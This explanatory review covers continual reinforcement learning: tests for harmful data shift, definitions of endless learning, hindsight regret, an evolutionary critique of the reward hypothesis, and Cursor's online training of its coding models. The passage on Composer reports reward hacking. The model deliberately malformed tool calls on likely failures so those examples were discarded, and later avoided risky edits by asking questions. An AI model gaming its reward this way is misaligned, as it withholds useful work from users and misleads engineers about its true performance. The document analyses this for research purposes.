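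In one experiment, pictures of clothes, shoes and accessories represented customers' orders, and a shop had to divide its shelf space among the three groups. A harmless shift changed which kinds of clothes people ordered but not the share of each group. A harmful shift changed the best division of the shelves but barely affected the shop's costs. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each of three tests raised an alarm, for the largest shifts in the paper's main results.

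| Shift | Zheng and colleagues' test | Test for any change in the data | Test for a change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful | 68% | 66% | 4% |

The general test detected the harmful shift about as often as the new one, but it raised an alarm every time for the harmless shift too. When the harmful shift was a third as large, the new test raised an alarm in only 14% of runs.

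Zheng and colleagues also applied their test to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard test for changes in the data raised an alarm at every check, while theirs first raised one in June 2016. The plan the department adopted in 2019 reduced the workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by then, though this doesn't confirm that the alarm came at the right time.

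The method assumes that the original decision was optimal and that the decision maker's preferences haven't changed. The first assumption rarely holds for a trained network, but engineers could still train a second network on recent data and compare it with the original. If the second network performs better on fresh data, a better network exists, but a worse result is only weak evidence that none does, because the engineers may have trained the second network badly.

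### Learning without a final answer

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, where the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Every such process has at least one optimal fixed policy, so a learner can look for one and stop once it has found it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this view of learning as finding a solution a dogma that the field should drop. They propose treating learning as adaptation instead and studying agents that keep improving. But they don't define adaptation, and they leave open how to measure an agent's progress when there is no solution to reach.

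Their paper supports its criticism with a quotation from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook: "Trying to maximize a quantity does not mean that that quantity is ever maximized." The passage also limits the criticism. A learner that is always 0.5 behind a rising mean still reduces its current error with every update. It has no final answer to reach, but its scoring rule stays the same, and a learner needs only that rule to improve.

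*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines endless learning precisely. It starts with a set of basic behaviours, called a basis. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be one basic behaviour. A learning rule picks one of these behaviours after each new experience. In the simpler wording of *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one basic behaviour for good. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

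Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a world that switches at random among ten grids, each with different walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 1 in 1,000 at each time step, and the agent can't see which grid it is in. They compared a learner that keeps its step size constant with one that shrinks its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising.

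Endless learning can help even when the environment's rules never change. Suppose the right answer alternates forever between 0 for 50 steps and 10 for 50 steps, and the learner can store only one number. If it never changes that number, its best choice is 5, which gives an average squared error of 25. A learner that moves its number a fifth of the way to the right answer at each step has an average squared error of about 5.6. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most real environments are like this because they are too complex for any agent to represent fully.

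Whether an agent is still learning depends on the chosen basis. In the alternating example, the rule "give the opposite of the last answer" is always right. If the basic behaviours are constants, an agent that follows this rule never stops learning, because it keeps switching between +1 and −1. But if the rule itself is one of the basic behaviours, the agent settled on it from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that a similar change of basis is possible in nearly every case. They argue that any definition of learning needs a reference point like this, and that in practice the hardware and the network's design narrow the choice. This is reasonable, but it means that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is still learning.

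Their definition also keeps optimization, because the "best" agents are the ones that maximise a stated measure of performance, such as average reward. The designer no longer looks for a final policy, but still looks for an optimal *agent*, one that changes its policy in the best possible way.

### Judging a learner by the situations it reaches

Bowling and Elelimy go further in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They point out that an agent in the real world can't go back and try again, so nobody can estimate its expected reward by restarting it many times. They also think continual learning should concern environments with no fixed optimal policy. They therefore judge an agent's behaviour in the situations it actually reaches.

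Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $G_t$ the reward over some period afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A "deviation" is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with a fixed policy from then on. The regret for not making that change is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid\text{deviate},h_t]-\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid\text{carry on},h_t]\Big)$$

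If this tends to zero for every deviation in a given set, the agent is "hindsight rational" for that set. When the deviations are fixed policies, the test resembles static regret. An agent that always answers 0 would pass it in the alternating example without learning. Bowling and Elelimy say the test requires continual learning because the agent has to pass in *every* environment, including ones where a different constant is better.

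They concede that the measure can't rank two agents, since each agent's actions lead it into different situations. The problem is serious when mistakes are permanent. If a recommendation system drives away all its users in the first week, nothing it does later can earn any reward. Its regret from then on is zero at every step, so its average regret tends to zero as well. The system gets a good score for doing as well as it could after the users left, even though its own actions drove them away.

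Bowling and Elelimy have given up the fixed optimum and the comparison with an ideal policy, but their agents' objective is still to maximise a sum of rewards.

### Search without an objective

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) try to supply the missing definition of adaptation. They describe it as ordinary optimization of fitness working together with a search for new forms that has no objective. This search separates their account from the ones above, and they explain it through three mechanisms from research on evolutionary algorithms.

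In *niching*, a new kind of organism escapes competition by living in a way no other organism does. A program can imitate this by sorting its candidates into boxes and comparing them only within each box. For example, it might sort designs for walking robots by their number of legs. The first six-legged design would survive even if it was much slower than the four-legged ones, and its descendants might be useful.

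*Coevolution* means that the environment changes along with the organisms. In the POET algorithm, each environment has its own "genome", and harder environments evolve as the agents master easier ones. This resembles frequency-dependent selection in ecology.

A *minimal criterion* is a pass mark. For example, every robot that crosses the room before its battery runs out gets to reproduce, regardless of its speed. Hamidi and Deacon connect minimal criteria to Simon's idea of satisficing.

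Such programs search differently from gradient descent, since no error signal guides the direction of their search. But they still depend on criteria that people chose, such as sorting the robots by legs and setting a pass mark. A pass mark is a scoring rule that gives 1 to every robot that passes and 0 to the rest. This rule has a huge number of equally good optima, so it can't explain why one of them appeared rather than another, but it does explain why the robots can cross a room.

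Hamidi accepts that a system whose criterion changes still has a criterion. At a seminar that Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* describes, someone asked him about the paired networks that make and detect fake images. He answered that each network still optimizes an explicit objective, even though its opponent keeps changing. The same could be said of AlphaZero's training by self-play.

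David Abel asked at the same seminar whether satisficing leaves open where the threshold comes from. Hamidi agreed that his account leaves this to evolution, but said that evolution needs particular mechanisms and that studying them explains more than saying "evolution did it". For a program that engineers write, the engineers choose the threshold.

### Goals that no single reward can express

Hamidi and Deacon also use their account to question the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and others proved in 2023 that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the goals of living things violate some of these axioms, although they say they are not contesting the hypothesis "on its own terms".

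One axiom, completeness, requires that an agent comparing any two outcomes either prefers one or values them equally. Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution breaks this axiom because grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and neither is better than the other. This seems to confuse ranking organisms with ranking outcomes by one agent's preferences. A grasshopper that can't be ranked against grass may still have complete preferences about its own meals. The example gives a reason to doubt that evolution maximises a single score, but not to doubt that an evolved animal could.

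The argument about independence is better. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions shouldn't reverse the preference. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its daily risk of death at or below 2%.

| Plan | Expected food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0% |
| Forage | 10 | 4% |
| Toss a coin to decide | 5 | 2% |

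Foraging breaks the limit, so the animal prefers to stay at home. Mixing each option equally with staying at home reverses this preference. Staying at home mixed with itself is still staying at home, but foraging becomes a coin toss between foraging and staying at home, which the animal prefers because it brings food within the limit. A single reward can't produce this reversal, because the expected reward of the coin toss would be halfway between the rewards of staying at home and foraging, so it couldn't be higher than both.

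Suppose the designer tries to fix this by subtracting 2.5 units of reward for each percentage point of risk. Foraging then scores $10-4\times2.5=0$, the same as staying at home, and so does every mixture of the two. The coin toss ties for best, but the reward gives the animal no reason to choose it over foraging every day.

The argument shows that some sensible goals need more than one number to express, but these goals can still involve optimization. The animal's goal has a clear optimum, which is to forage half the time, and a planner that handles constraints can find it. A system can therefore have an objective without having a single reward to add up.

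### Frozen weights, context and memory

A language model with frozen weights can also follow a moving optimum. The program discussed earlier outputs the average of the examples in its input. If its context holds only the nine most recent examples and the mean rises by 0.1 per step, its prediction is on average 0.5 behind. The learner that closes a fifth of the gap at each step has the same lag. If each example has a variance of 1, both also have the same error from noise, $1/9$. Nobody could tell the two apart by these numbers, although only the learner changes its stored parameters.

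Keeping more examples isn't always better. If the context holds every example since the beginning, the program weights them all equally and falls further behind as the environment changes.

The program has stopped learning under Abel and colleagues' definition if the basic behaviours are settings of the weights, but not if they are constant outputs. Behdin and colleagues likewise accept that in-context learning can in principle count as a rule for continual learning. They say it is an open question whether a model with a limited context can explore enough, or work out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

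Memory stored outside the context can let a system keep learning across sessions. Suppose an agent keeps a single number in a file, reads it at the start of every session, and moves it a fifth of the way towards each new example. The agent's weights never change and its context may be nearly empty, but it follows the rising mean with the same lag of 0.5. If it stops updating the file, its estimate stays fixed while the mean keeps rising, as a frozen model's would. Anyone testing whether such an agent adapts therefore has to decide whether the file is part of the agent, just as with the thermostat and its designers.

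The rule for using the context or the file still comes from training. If that rule suits only slow changes, the system will keep applying it when changes become fast, just as the trained attention layer kept using its step size when it was wrong for the new inputs.

### Weights that change after release

Most reinforcement learning systems learn before release and then stay fixed until engineers retrain them. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward and can't represent an optimal policy. They make an exception for a checkers program that has solved the game, since it has nothing left to learn.

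They list four kinds of change after release. The system's own actions may alter its environment, as when recommendations change people's tastes. The environment may change for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn machinery. The system may encounter something new. Finally, people may change the goal, which changes the scoring rule itself. The first three can move the optimum while the scoring rule stays the same.

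The code editor Cursor is one of their examples. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

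$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so the company releases an updated version and collects new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. The rule about 25% can stay the same while the suggestions that satisfy it change with programmers' habits.

By the company's own figures, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), so most of the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones. Behdin and colleagues present this as a benefit of learning continuously, but they compare a new model with an old one. The company might have achieved the same gain by training the model further on users' reactions and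 then freezing it. A better test would freeze one copy, keep updating another and compare them some months later.

Continual learning also doesn't always do much better than regular retraining. In the example of the rising mean, if engineers reset a frozen model exactly to the mean every eight steps, the gap would grow from 0.1 to 0.8 before each reset. The squared gap would average 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the learner that closes a fifth of the gap at every step. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule, but object that people usually decide when to retrain and may not know when the system needs it.

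In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Training also exposed faults in the reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer formatted a tool call incorrectly, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make these errors on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward. The engineers then began counting the errors as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed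 that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward again.

In both cases the model was getting better at earning the reward as written, so "optimizing" describes the training well. Over a longer period, the reward changed too, so no single reward covers the whole history. The engineers were adjusting it towards something they had not written down, roughly what programmers find useful. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report, though this is true only of attempts that somebody notices.

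Some people consider fixed policies safer because engineers can test them thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes. Both points are sound. Cursor runs its standard tests on every new version of Composer before releasing it, but a deeper study of a model's goals may take weeks, and by then users might be working with a version dozens of updates later.
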